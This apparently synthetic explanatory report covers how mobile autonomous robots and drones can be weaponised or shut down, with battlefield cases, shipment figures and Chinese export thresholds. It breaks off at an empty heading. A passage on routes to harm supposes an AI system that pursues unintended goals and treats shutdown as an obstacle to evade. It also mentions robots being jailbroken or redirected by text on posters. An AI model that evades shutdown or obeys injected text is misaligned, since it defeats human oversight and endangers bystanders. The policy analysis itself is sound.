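# Whether Mobile Autonomous AI Systems Can Be Weaponised, and How They Can Be Limited or Shut Down

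## What is a mobile autonomous AI system, and what does weaponising one mean?

A mobile autonomous AI system is a machine that moves through the physical world and chooses its own actions for some time without human direction. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery drones, four-legged inspection robots, humanoids and crewless boats. To weaponise such a machine is to build, adapt, take over or direct it so that it injures people or destroys property on purpose. Armies do this openly, and criminals can try it with machines bought from a shop. Some researchers also worry that the AI running a machine could weaponise it against the wishes of everyone responsible for it.

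The literature uses several names for roughly the same thing. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, a paper on risks and policy, describe AI that is grounded in the physical world and learns through perception and action. They concede that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term used to distinguish new robots from old ones. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a laboratory for the safety of such machines, prefer "physical AI", meaning AI that acts on the world directly, through at least one motor or other moving part, rather than through a human intermediary. Their term is a little wider because it includes an automated production line bolted to a factory floor.

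### Mobile, autonomous, highly capable

A system can have one of the three properties without the others. A remote-controlled toy car is mobile, but a person steers it. A thermostat is autonomous in a thin sense because it can switch the heating on and off for months unattended, but it is fixed to a wall and follows one rule. A chatbot that solves a hard mathematical problem and then waits for the next question is highly capable, but it doesn't move or act unprompted. "Highly capable" here means able to cope with many kinds of task and with unfamiliar situations, which is different from doing one thing very well.

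Perlo and colleagues describe embodied AI as the overlap between systems that have bodies and systems that can reason. Classical industrial robots have bodies but little autonomy or reasoning, while many software agents can reason but have no body. Systems outside this overlap can also be dangerous. A drone that a person flies by hand into a target can kill, even though it is only mobile. Autonomy and capability affect how many people are needed to carry out an attack, how far from its operator the machine can work, and how hard it is to stop.

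"Mobile" has a second sense, which describes software that can copy itself to other computers. This matters for shutdown because removing a robot's battery stops that robot, but if the program that directed it also runs on a server in another country, the program keeps running and may be able to direct another machine. Alt and colleagues raise a further possibility, robots that build and maintain other robots, including copies of themselves, though copying hardware needs factories and parts. Below, "mobile" means a machine that moves unless the text refers to software.

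### From sensor to movement

For example, a four-legged robot on its night round at a power station might have to walk to a pressure gauge and read it. Heavy models can carry depth cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), gas detectors and thermal cameras, according to Yicai Global's *Industrial-Grade Robodogs Make Up 40% of Global Shipments in First Half* (2026).

Perception software turns the raw measurements into a map showing the floor, the railing and a toolbox that was not on the walkway last night. The toolbox blocks the direct route, so planning software plots a detour to the left. Control software breaks the detour into footsteps and computes, many times a second, how hard each joint has to push to keep the body upright. The motors turn the joints, sensors in the legs measure the result, and the cycle begins again. Throughout, a radio link carries the task in and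 the gauge reading and video out. It also lets a remote operator order a halt.

Alt and colleagues divide the chain into four layers (perceiving, understanding the situation and the task, planning, and acting) and note that a fault or intrusion in one layer affects every later layer. If the perception software labels a person as a post, even a planner that works perfectly will plan to walk past the person as if they were a post.

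The links also differ in how much delay they tolerate. A robot can take an extra second to choose a route without harm, but a one-second delay in balance control makes it fall. Some of the software therefore has to run in fast loops close to the motors, even if the rest runs elsewhere.

### What a robot foundation model adds

Engineers wrote or trained the planning and control software in older robots for one machine and a narrow set of tasks. A robot foundation model is a large trained model that turns camera images and instructions into plans or movements for many kinds of robot. Many are vision-language-action models. A language model produces text by predicting the next token, a fragment of a word. Perlo and colleagues describe control in vision-language-action models as the same sort of prediction, over a sequence that mixes pieces of images and text.

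Alt and colleagues discuss the example of π0.5, which can do chores in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. This ability came from more than web text and images. In the training mixture, 97.6% of the examples were data from different robots, web images with questions and answers, and hand-labelled subtasks. The model also does more than predict tokens, because a separate component generates each short stretch of movement as a whole.

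It is uncertain how general these models are. Alt and colleagues report that models trained on large and varied robot datasets still fail on unfamiliar handling tasks, perform worse with new objects and surroundings, and need adapting to each robot body. Even so, the move towards general models matters for weaponisation, because people need less engineering skill to give a robot a new task, including a harmful one, when it takes instructions in ordinary language. Robots that share a model also share its flaws. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which robots run by language models inherited the models' weakness to jailbreaking, which means using inputs that get a model to break its own safety rules.

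Who can withdraw an AI model depends on where it runs. An onboard model runs on the machine itself, so it keeps working without a connection, such as in a tunnel, and even after its maker has gone bankrupt. A cloud-run model runs on distant servers that the machine must reach, so the company that runs the servers can watch for suspicious requests, refuse them, and cut a customer off. Many designs can mix the two, with slow planning in the cloud and balance control on the machine. If the connection to such a robot is cut, it receives no new plans but can still move its legs. Its maker has to program beforehand whether it then sits down, stands still or carries on with its last task. This is called its lost-link behaviour.

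Both arrangements have drawbacks. Alt and colleagues warn that a permanent connection for control and updates creates security risks and privacy problems. Without one, they add, shutting down a fleet may mean sending people to warehouses, hospitals and private homes, which limits how quickly it can be done. Openly published models are even harder to shut down, because the developer cannot stop a downloaded copy by switching off a server.

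### Five routes to harm

Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI into physical, informational, economic and social ones. The last three include surveillance by roaming sensors, lost jobs and unclear liability. They divide the physical risks into purposeful and accidental harm. Their examples of accidental harm include a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table, and a swarm (a group of machines that coordinate) that gets stuck in a jam and runs people over while trying to free itself. Weaponisation is a purposeful harm, but the term doesn't specify whose purpose it serves, and whose purpose it is largely determines who remains willing and able to stop the machine.

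Some machines are built as weapons. Their makers, the armies that buy them and the commanders who launch them all intend them to harm someone, lawfully or not. A commander can decide not to launch one, and can recall it after launch if its design and radio link allow. Governments can refuse to buy such weapons or agree to limit their use. After launch, the people a weapon is aimed at can only defend themselves.

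A civilian machine becomes a weapon when someone gives it a harmful payload. A payload is anything the machine carries beyond what it needs to move and sense. In such cases the person who loads the machine intends the harm, not the maker or seller. That person is usually also the operator, so the operator's stop button doesn't protect others, and protection depends on the maker's built-in limits, sellers and the police. Payloads are hard to ban outright because customers buy these machines to carry things. Yicai Global lists robotic arms, laser cutting devices and wireless base stations among the modules that heavier robot dogs can carry for firefighting and searches after disasters. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry regards certain legged robots as dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, and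 will require export licences for them from 29 December 2026.

When an outsider takes over a machine, only the intruder intends harm. The owner and maker both want the machine stopped, and they have the proper controls unless the intruder has locked them out. If the machine runs on a foundation model, the intruder may not need to break into a computer. Alt and colleagues mention trials in which text on posters and bags interfered with real robots because the model treated the text as an instruction. A jailbreak counts as a takeover only if an outsider does it. An owner who gets his own robot to ignore its safety rules resembles the person who loads a payload, since no innocent operator is left to intervene.

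A mobile machine can be used as a weapon without a payload if its own mass and speed do the damage. The energy of a moving body is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 35-kilogram humanoid walking at 1.5 metres a second carries about 40 joules, while a two-tonne car at 50 kilometres an hour carries about 193,000, nearly five thousand times as much. This kind of weaponisation therefore concerns vehicles far more than walking robots. The attacker may be the owner or an intruder, and a search for weapons would find nothing. The maker can stop such an attack by building in collision avoidance that no user can switch off, as can anyone able to halt the vehicle remotely, and street barriers work regardless of the software.

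On the last route, an AI system harms people against everyone's instructions, either because it pursues a goal its makers did not mean to give it or because it pursues a permitted goal by forbidden means. Perlo and colleagues list misaligned behaviour among the causes of accidental harm, which is right if only people can have purposes. But unlike a broken brake, a capable system with a goal might treat a shutdown as an obstacle and try to get around it. An order to stop may have to pass through the software that is at fault, so a stop that bypasses that software matters more here than on any other route. Alt and colleagues point out that even this might not be safe from a robot able to alter its own body. They present their account of these larger risks as current intuitions, based on argument and on what is known about language models, and they describe no case of a robot behaving this way.

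### Human control in, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand classifies machines that use force by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot attack until a person orders that attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop the attack. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. On-the-loop supervision is limited by the quality of the radio link and the time available, so a person with two seconds to judge each of forty drones cannot supervise them effectively.

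An autonomous weapon system is any weapon, whatever its form, that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. Anews explains in an account of the United Nations talks on these weapons that the person who activates one may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. By contrast, the operator of a remotely piloted drone can keep every decision about targets and force, even from a thousand kilometres away and with an autopilot holding the aircraft level.

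Autonomy in movement and autonomy in attack are separate, though arguments about "killer robots" often confuse them. A robot dog that climbs stairs unaided is not an autonomous weapon if a soldier aims and fires its gun by remote control. A fixed gun that picks its own targets is an autonomous weapon even though it never moves. An autonomous weapon also doesn't need AI, as Anews notes; a sensor and a simple rule about what to attack can be enough. Terminal guidance is a borderline case. A person chooses the target, but software steers the drone over the last stretch without a radio link, so the person usually cannot reverse that choice. States still disagree about where the legal line should be.

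### How many such machines there are

Two of the five routes start from civilian machines that someone loads or takes over, so it matters how many of these machines exist. The newest count for humanoids is from Counterpoint, a market research firm, which found that more than 16,000 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put first-half shipments at just over 22,000. For the same period, Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), and IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026).

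China's industry ministry gives a much higher figure. Wei Wei, who heads its science and technology department, said in October that humanoid robot production had exceeded 40,000 by the end of June and would pass 100,000 for the year (Zhang Jiaqi, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). In August, Counterpoint forecast just over 50,000 for the whole world in 2026.

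Unsold stock probably does not explain the gap. China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) cites the prospectus of Unitree, one of the two largest makers, which built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. The difference between built and sold is about 9%, whereas the ministry's figure is nearly double Counterpoint's. The ministry's 40,000 may instead cover all years up to June. An earlier report put China's 2025 shipments at about 14,400, and adding Counterpoint's first-half figure gives about 36,000. However, Global Times gives the 40,000 as output for the first half of 2026, and the head of a Chinese industry group claimed more than 40,000 were shipped in those six months, without disclosing how his group counted. The research firms' figures agree better with one another, and 38,000 for nine months is the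 safer number to use.

The firms agree less about what the robots are used for. Counterpoint assigned more than 60% of first-half shipments to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Smart Analytics Global assigned more than 70% to industrial and commercial uses. The difference may come from how each firm classifies robots rented out for entertainment, such as dancing at a shop opening. Prices are falling within reach of households. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* gives a starting price of 19,999 yuan, about 3,000 dollars, for PrimeBOT's two models.

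Four-legged robots are more numerous. Yicai Global reported that Counterpoint counted about 35,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 and expects more than 90,000 for the year. About a fifth of the first-half shipments, some 7,000, were medium and large heavy-duty models; the small models carry up to 20 kilograms while moving. The ministry put the Chinese share of world sales at nearly 70%, while Counterpoint put it at nearly 90%, according to 1news.az's *China introduces restrictions on robot exports*. Estimates for 2025 differ more. Counterpoint's first-half figure equals three quarters of its 2025 total, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint 数据：四足机器人 2026H1 全球出货约 3.5 万台，达 2025 全年 3/4* (2026), which implies about 47,000 for that year. A Chinese industry alliance quoted by CNMRA estimated 82,000, even without desktop-sized models.

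## Have such machines already been used as weapons?

Armies have used mobile machines as weapons on a very large scale, above all in Ukraine. It is harder to establish how autonomous those machines were. Most armed drones there still have a human pilot, while a smaller number can finish an attack after the pilot has lost contact. There are only a handful of reports of drones choosing their own targets, mostly from one side in a war or from drone makers.

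### Machines that a person steers

Russia and Ukraine have deployed millions of drones since February 2022. Those under full human control are the most numerous and cause most of the casualties, according to VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*. The pilot watches the camera feed, steers by radio or fibre-optic cable, and decides when to strike. Other drones fly to coordinates entered before launch, which takes a good autopilot but no judgement about what is there. Russia's Shahed drones, which Iran first supplied, typically work this way, according to *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), and Russia launched hundreds of drones at Ukrainian cities each night in 2025.

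President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced in 2026 that Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian position without infantry, using only drones and ground robots, and that the Russian soldiers had surrendered. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* adds that Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of that year, about 240 a day. The figure doesn't separate attacks from deliveries, and robots in this war spend much of their time carrying supplies and retrieving the wounded. The capture also doesn't show that the robots acted autonomously. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, examined a comparable attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024 and found that soldiers had steered the ground robots by remote control.

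Armed groups and individuals have carried out attacks using the same simple kinds of control. Islamic State dropped small bombs from hobby quadcopters during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. In August 2018, two drones carrying explosives blew up near a parade in Caracas where Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking. Mexican drug cartels have bombed rivals and soldiers with commercial drones, and in July 2024 the Houthi movement in Yemen killed a man in Tel Aviv with a long-range drone. In Dallas in July 2016, police killed a gunman with an explosive charge on a bomb-disposal robot that they steered remotely.

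These cases show that an attacker needs only a pilot and a machine that can carry something, though they don't show how common such attacks are. A rule aimed only at autonomous weapons would therefore not cover most of this violence.

### Machines that finish an attack a person began

Terminal guidance has the best evidence of regular combat use of any form of autonomy. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, writes in Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) that in November 2025 a Ukrainian drone lost its radio link on the way to what was probably a Russian tank and still struck it.

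VTC News describes another such attack near Borysivka, a village under Russian control. Two ordinary drones had already crashed because Russian jamming cut their links. A third crew then flew a Bumblebee, a small quadcopter with onboard AI. The navigator compared the camera picture with a digital map and confirmed that the building was the right one. The pilot locked on to it and flipped a switch that handed control to the drone. The drone lost contact near the ground but kept the building in view and exploded against its outer wall. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt anyone.

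The Bumblebee had made more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, according to its maker's documents, and pilots say the number has since multiplied. Manufacturers have reason to overstate such figures, but Russian analysts, who had no reason to promote the Bumblebee, also wrote two technical reports on a damaged one recovered at the front.

CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers and found that terminal guidance raises hit rates several times over, which explains why both armies want it. But Ukraine's forces bought only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about one for every 200 of the roughly two million drones of all kinds that the country built that year. Ukraine has since put guidance modules into mass production, but McAuliffe knows of no reliable estimate of how many such drones either side now flies.

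McAuliffe reports that Russia has added similar equipment to some of its Geran drones, the version of the Shahed that it builds itself. Ukrainian military intelligence found an Nvidia computer in one upgraded model. *Ukraine's one-time test* says that some variants recognise and switch targets on their own, whereas UNITED24 Media reports only that the computer "is believed to enable" target recognition and terminal guidance. The more cautious wording is better, because finding a computer that could run such software does not show that the software was installed or that it worked.

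Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* describes a separate development, the use of swarms. It relays a Wall Street Journal account of a night mission in which three Ukrainian drones flew towards a Russian position and decided among themselves when to strike. This gave the drones real control, but deciding when to attack is a much smaller power than choosing whom to attack. Three drones are also far fewer than the thousands that McAuliffe fears could become impossible to supervise.

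### Machines that choose the target

The best-known claim of an autonomous killing concerns Libya. In 2020 the government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back forces led by Khalifa Haftar. A United Nations (2021) panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target. The panel said the autonomous systems had been programmed to attack without a data link to the operator.

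The panel's wording does not establish that a machine had killed someone on its own initiative for the first time, though many people read it that way. Because the panel wrote "or", it is unclear which weapon attacked whom. Its remark about programming describes only what the weapons could do, and an operator can also fly the Kargu-2 by hand, according to a casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The two paragraphs that mention autonomous weapons give no date, place or victim for any attack by a Kargu-2.

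In the panel's next paragraph, "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which are vehicles carrying missiles. An article from The Verge in the ICRC's casebook misreads the phrase as losses among his troops, which made the claim look stronger. The panel based this part of its work on confidential military contacts, reporting by the UN mission, published analyses and social media commentary, so outsiders cannot retrace it. The Lieber Institute's legal analysis *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (June 2021) refers only to a "possible use" of autonomous weapons. Libya is good evidence that such weapons had reached a battlefield by 2020, but not that one killed a person without an operator's decision.

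A second claim, made public in June 2026, concerns a test about two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode" cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he told New Scientist at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

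The claim rests on Kokhanovskyy's word, and Kyiv has not confirmed it, as Gerald Mako notes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). There is no video of the test, and people inferred the deaths from what piloted drones showed on later flights, according to *Ukraine's one-time test*. McAuliffe mentions reports that the drones were preprogrammed, in which case they may not have selected anyone at all. Kokhanovskyy may well be telling the truth, but he makes drones, and a story about how deadly they are could help his business.

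Ukraine's defence ministry requires people to verify targets in the final stages of an attack, McAuliffe writes. Yet Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister or only just out of office, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had struck in Russian-occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. He gave no date for the strike and said that Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. His statement deserves more weight than the developer's because he had been responsible for the rules that the drone appears to break, but there is no wreckage or footage for anyone else to examine.

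Ukrainian analysts took apart recovered Russian V2U drones and found a small Nvidia computer suited to running AI software. Such drones can navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Variants from late 2025 no longer had the communications equipment an operator would use. McAuliffe concludes that the V2U's systems are set up to select and attack targets without help after launch. This is much stronger evidence of the drone's capabilities than of how any particular V2U was used.

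The case with the most physical evidence is a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small drone flew towards a petrol station, hit a nearby wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (The New York Times) that operators had sent the drone to that station and left its software to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

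Investigators found Nvidia computers and no antennas in the wreckage of drones from this and other strikes on the city. Nvidia confirmed the make of the computer from the newspaper's photographs of two unexploded drones. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that the missing antennas prove little by themselves, because a drone on a preprogrammed route needs none either. The software is the important evidence. Ukrainian officials say the module was unencrypted and its code revealed which types of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

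That reading of the code comes from one of the warring sides. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS therefore said that, if the findings hold up, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Semafor's headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), overstates the drone's autonomy. A person picked the petrol station and the software picked a spot within it, which McAuliffe calls a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, described the machine as a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects.

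The difference affects who is to blame. The people who launched the drone, not its software, decided to attack a place where civilians buy fuel. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that they gave up control over the final choice, and the drone then failed to get around a building. A drone with better software might have hit the tanks, and it is far from obvious that fewer people would have died.

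### Robot dogs and humanoids

Armed legged robots have so far drawn attention mainly at exhibitions and exercises. American companies displayed a robot dog with a rifle at an army trade show in 2021, and the Chinese army brought one to joint exercises with Cambodia in 2024. These events show that a four-legged robot can carry a gun, but they give little evidence of whether it can find an enemy in rubble or keep its aim after a fall.

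Humanoids are further from combat, though China's military has shown interest in them. In September 2026, Reuters' *From dance floor to war* reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, patents, studies and other records. They show military institutions testing humanoids against battlefield requirements and trying to buy robots and training technology. This work accelerated in 2025 and 2026. Reuters found no evidence that China had placed an armed humanoid in an operational unit.

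One of the studies, from August 2025, models an assault on an occupied building. Six "combat robots", which could be humanoids, robot dogs or crewless vehicles, work with soldiers in two teams and clear the building room by room. The researchers, at a test centre of China's National University of Defense Technology, expected the equipment to be available within five to ten years. They did not specify what weapons the robots would carry or how the robots would treat civilians in the building.

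The Chinese army's reported purchases are modest compared with the combat roles that its newspaper, PLA Daily, has imagined for humanoid robots. RMF24's *Chiny tworzą armię humanoidalnych robotów. Bezpośredni udział na polu walki* reports that the army sought one humanoid with installation and training in May 2025, and set aside about 300,000 dollars in June 2026 for a system to collect and label sensor data. The state arms company Norinco has shown a humanoid called Fuxi for guard duty and patrols, which an operator can direct remotely. UNN's *China is preparing humanoid robots for combat operations* describes a PLA Daily article that imagined humanoids moving from support to direct combat, but using weapons only after a person had confirmed the target. A later PLA Daily article, summarised in Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Trung Quốc phát triển robot hình người trong quân sự*, foresaw control passing in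 stages from remote operation to full autonomy. The two articles are commentary rather than doctrine, but they suggest that Chinese military writers have not settled on a permanent role for the operator.

The United States is exploring the same idea. In 2025 its army opened a contest for "militarised" humanoids, whose possible roles include reconnaissance, handling dangerous materials and urban combat. The follow-on funding of up to 1.25 million dollars would pay for prototypes rather than a fleet, and Terrill (2026) writes in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* that mass production is a long way off. Rzeczpospolita reports that the first humanoids have already appeared at the front in Ukraine, and that armed ones are planned to follow.

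The pace is slow partly because present humanoids use a lot of energy and are unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a defence institute in Taiwan, told Reuters that hands and feet could in theory help inside buildings, tunnels and ships, but she expects machines with wheels, tracks or four legs to be cheaper and easier to field in numbers for simpler scouting and supply work. Armies can also already buy drones that deliver explosives to a target far more cheaply than a walking machine.

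### How common is autonomous killing?

At the UN talks in Geneva in November 2026, activists said that armed drones that can strike independently had been used in select instances in conflict zones but had not been widely rolled out (Associated Press report, carried by WFTV, 2026). Campaigners for a ban have good reason to stress how far the technology has spread, so their restraint makes this estimate somewhat more credible.

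Field research mostly supports them, and CSIS is even more sceptical, reporting that no systems on the Ukrainian battlefield independently find, select and attack targets. But the operations and purchases that The Decoder describes from the CSIS study date from 2024, before Russia fielded the V2U and before the strike on Zaporizhzhia, so the study cannot establish what was happening in late 2026. McAuliffe, writing in September 2026, estimates that drones with any autonomous function, even just terminal guidance, are a small percentage of the millions both sides have used. Drones that choose targets must be a smaller share still.

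The disagreement is partly about what counts as a fully autonomous weapon. One expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* thinks it is too early to speak of such weapons, because an operator will still be needed. But he also describes a drone that an operator guides to an area, where it loses contact and then searches for and identifies the target by itself. If the drone goes on to attack, many diplomats would call it an autonomous weapon. UNN also reports that AI helps to select and recognise targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian supply lines that Ukrainian units show. If that is right, machines choose targets more often than the activists believe, although viewers cannot tell from a video of a strike whether a person or a machine chose the target.

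Israel's Harpy drone, on sale since the 1990s, also counts as an autonomous weapon. It circles until it detects a radar transmitter, then dives on it. Only certain military equipment gives off the signal it targets, whereas the newer systems rely on camera images, in which a soldier and a farmer can look much the same.

Mobile autonomous systems had been weaponised well before the war in Ukraine. Autonomous killing is routine only if one counts terminal guidance, where a person has already chosen the target. Machines that choose their own targets have probably been used a few times, with no certain count of the dead, but that could change quickly. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reports Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, and McAuliffe considers hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones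 on one battlefield plausible within a few years.

The public may be slow to learn that such a machine has been used as a weapon. Mako points out that a piloted drone sends back video and leaves its operator with a log, while a drone without a data link may leave neither. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had a readable module. If the next module is encrypted or burns, investigators may be unable to tell whether a person or a program picked the target, and the number of documented cases will then be lower than the real number.

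## Which capabilities make misuse serious?

A capability makes misuse worse if it lets one machine do more damage or reach people who would otherwise be safe, lets fewer people carry out an attack, or makes the machine harder to stop. The abilities that look most alarming on video are not always the most important. Cheap drones, for example, changed the fighting in Ukraine before many of them carried any AI.

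### Speed, range and payload

Most robots can't do much damage by running into people. An 80-kilogram robot moving at 20 kilometres an hour has about 1.2 kilojoules of kinetic energy, the same as a man of that weight running at that speed. That is enough to knock someone over and perhaps break a bone. The two-tonne car from the earlier comparison, moving at 50 kilometres an hour, has about 193 kilojoules, roughly 156 times as much, and can kill without any alteration. One kilogram of TNT releases more than 4,000 kilojoules, so the robot is dangerous mainly because of what it carries.

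Speed also shortens the time people have to react. The robot in the example covers 11 metres in two seconds. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine had only recently begun to shoot down more than half of Russia's jet-powered drones. At a rate of 55%, 45 of every hundred still get through. Without a matching figure for slower drones flying the same routes, it is unclear how much of this is due to speed.

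Range lets an attacker stay far from the target and enlarges the area that defenders have to watch, which grows with the square of the distance. A machine that can travel one kilometre must start within an area of about three square kilometres around its target, but one that can travel 15 kilometres could start anywhere within about 700 square kilometres.

Ground robots began covering such distances unaided later than aircraft did. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025) found that Ukrainian companies had barely explored autonomous navigation on the ground. By October 2026, a Ukrainian regiment's ground robot had driven 19 kilometres autonomously on a supply mission near Kharkiv, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). Delivering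 a bomb would require the same driving as delivering water. This was the regiment's first such trip, however, so it is little evidence of how often the robot would get stuck.

People also can't tell what a drone is for from its design, only how much it can carry. CSIS describes how Ukrainian crews moved to larger quadcopters that carry heavier loads further, and how one airframe can serve as an attack drone, a bomber, a scout or a radio relay depending on what people attach to it.

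### Stairs and rough ground

Steps, kerbs and rubble protect people from most wheeled machines, but less so from legged robots. Morningstar analyst Kangyuxiao Li says in AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* that legged robots' ability to climb stairs and cross uneven ground is useful for inspections and disaster response, but also for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. Official Chinese videos have shown armed robot dogs doing both, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國管制人形、帶腿機器人出口 強化科技戰略布局*, though such videos may omit failed attempts.

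Small drones can already fly over rubble and through an open window, so legs mostly add endurance and weight. A quadcopter drains its battery just staying in the air, while a robot dog can stand in a corridor for a long time using very little power. This makes legged robots more worrying for surveillance inside buildings, or for a siege, than for a quick attack in the open.

### An official list of sensitive features

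China's government has published an unusually detailed view of which legged robots matter to armies. On 30 November 2026 its commerce ministry and customs agency announced that exporters would need licences for certain models from 29 December. IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026) reprints the announcement, which sets these thresholds:

| Feature | Robots that walk on feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
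|---|---|---|
| Weight | At least 80 kg with batteries, under rated load, or at least 65 kg without batteries | Same |
| Working temperature | Stable at 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below | Same |
| Communications | Radio or satellite | Same |
| Top speed | At least 20 km/h | At least 25 km/h |
| Maximum range | At least 15 km | At least 25 km |
| Longest jump | At least 60 cm | At least 100 cm |
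| Highest obstacle climbed | At least 30 cm | At least 80 cm |

Under the Chinese text, a robot needs a licence if it has any one (任一) of the listed characteristics, so a light, slow robot needs one if it works reliably at −30°C. A joint needs a licence only if its maker designed it specially for a controlled robot and it exceeds both 200 newton-metres of torque and 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its own weight.

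The communications entry could cover almost everything if "radio" included ordinary Wi-Fi. The Chinese word, 电台, usually means a radio set or station rather than any wireless connection, and the announcement doesn't define it. Rui Ma, founder of the consultancy Tech Buzz China, told AP that many of Unitree's small four-legged robots were unlikely to be affected, which can only be right if Wi-Fi doesn't count as radio.

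The thresholds also leave out a lot. Steps in most buildings are less than 20 centimetres high, so a robot can climb an ordinary staircase without reaching the 30-centimetre limit. Payload has no separate limit, even though it accounts for most of the harm a robot dog could do. Nor does the list for complete robots mention recognising targets or acting without an operator. Separate controls on software and technology designed for legged robots cover those abilities, including systems for training models, task decision-making, navigation and cooperation among several robots.

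The commerce ministry's spokesperson, quoted in Global Times, raised concerns about reconnaissance and explosives disposal, neither of which involves firing a weapon. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, went further and told the newspaper that some of the robots could end up in regional armed conflicts. The list is good evidence of what Chinese officials think a foreign army would want. Criminals would want some of the same capabilities, but few would need a robot that works at −30°C.

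### Why most humanoids are exempt

News organisations disagreed about whether the controls cover humanoids. *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, described limits on some of China's most advanced humanoids. AP wrote that finished two-legged machines appeared to be broadly exempt. The text of the controls supports AP's account, because it excludes robots with one or two legs unless someone could join them together into a controlled machine.

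The exemption covers finished humanoids, but the software and technology controls still apply to all legged robots, which the announcement defines as robots that move on one or more legs. The controlled technologies include robot arms and dexterous hands, which humanoids need far more than robot dogs do. A company could therefore export a finished humanoid freely but need a licence to export the design of its hands. It is less clear how officials will treat control software already installed in an exempt robot.

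The announcement gives no reason for the exemption. AP's interpretation is that humanoids have "limited potential for military uses". Ma's comparison supports this, since four-legged and wheel-legged robots usually move and balance better than humanoids and cope better outdoors. Trade may be another reason. China made 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times, and it has little to gain from holding up sales to universities. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the rules are meant to keep ordinary robots on sale while controlling the best ones and their core components.

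Other experts take the danger of humanoids more seriously. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, said that they could carry supplies on a battlefield but could also be modified into lethal weapons, according to a Global Times report quoted by Rediff. In July 2025 an article in the Chinese army's newspaper warned that large-scale use of military humanoids could lead to indiscriminate killing and accidental deaths, according to ZDNet Korea's *중국군 "휴머노이드 로봇, 무차별 살인 가능" 경고*. The army newspaper also said that humanoids were slower, more expensive, more complicated and less adaptable to different surroundings than other uncrewed systems, and would not replace them.

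These views are compatible. Song is right that a machine with hands can be made lethal, but drones remain cheaper for an attacker, as they are for an army. For now, that is a good reason to control robot dogs first. The reason would be weaker if humanoids could reliably open doors, use tools and work in places built for people, all without a human operator.

### Recognising people and objects

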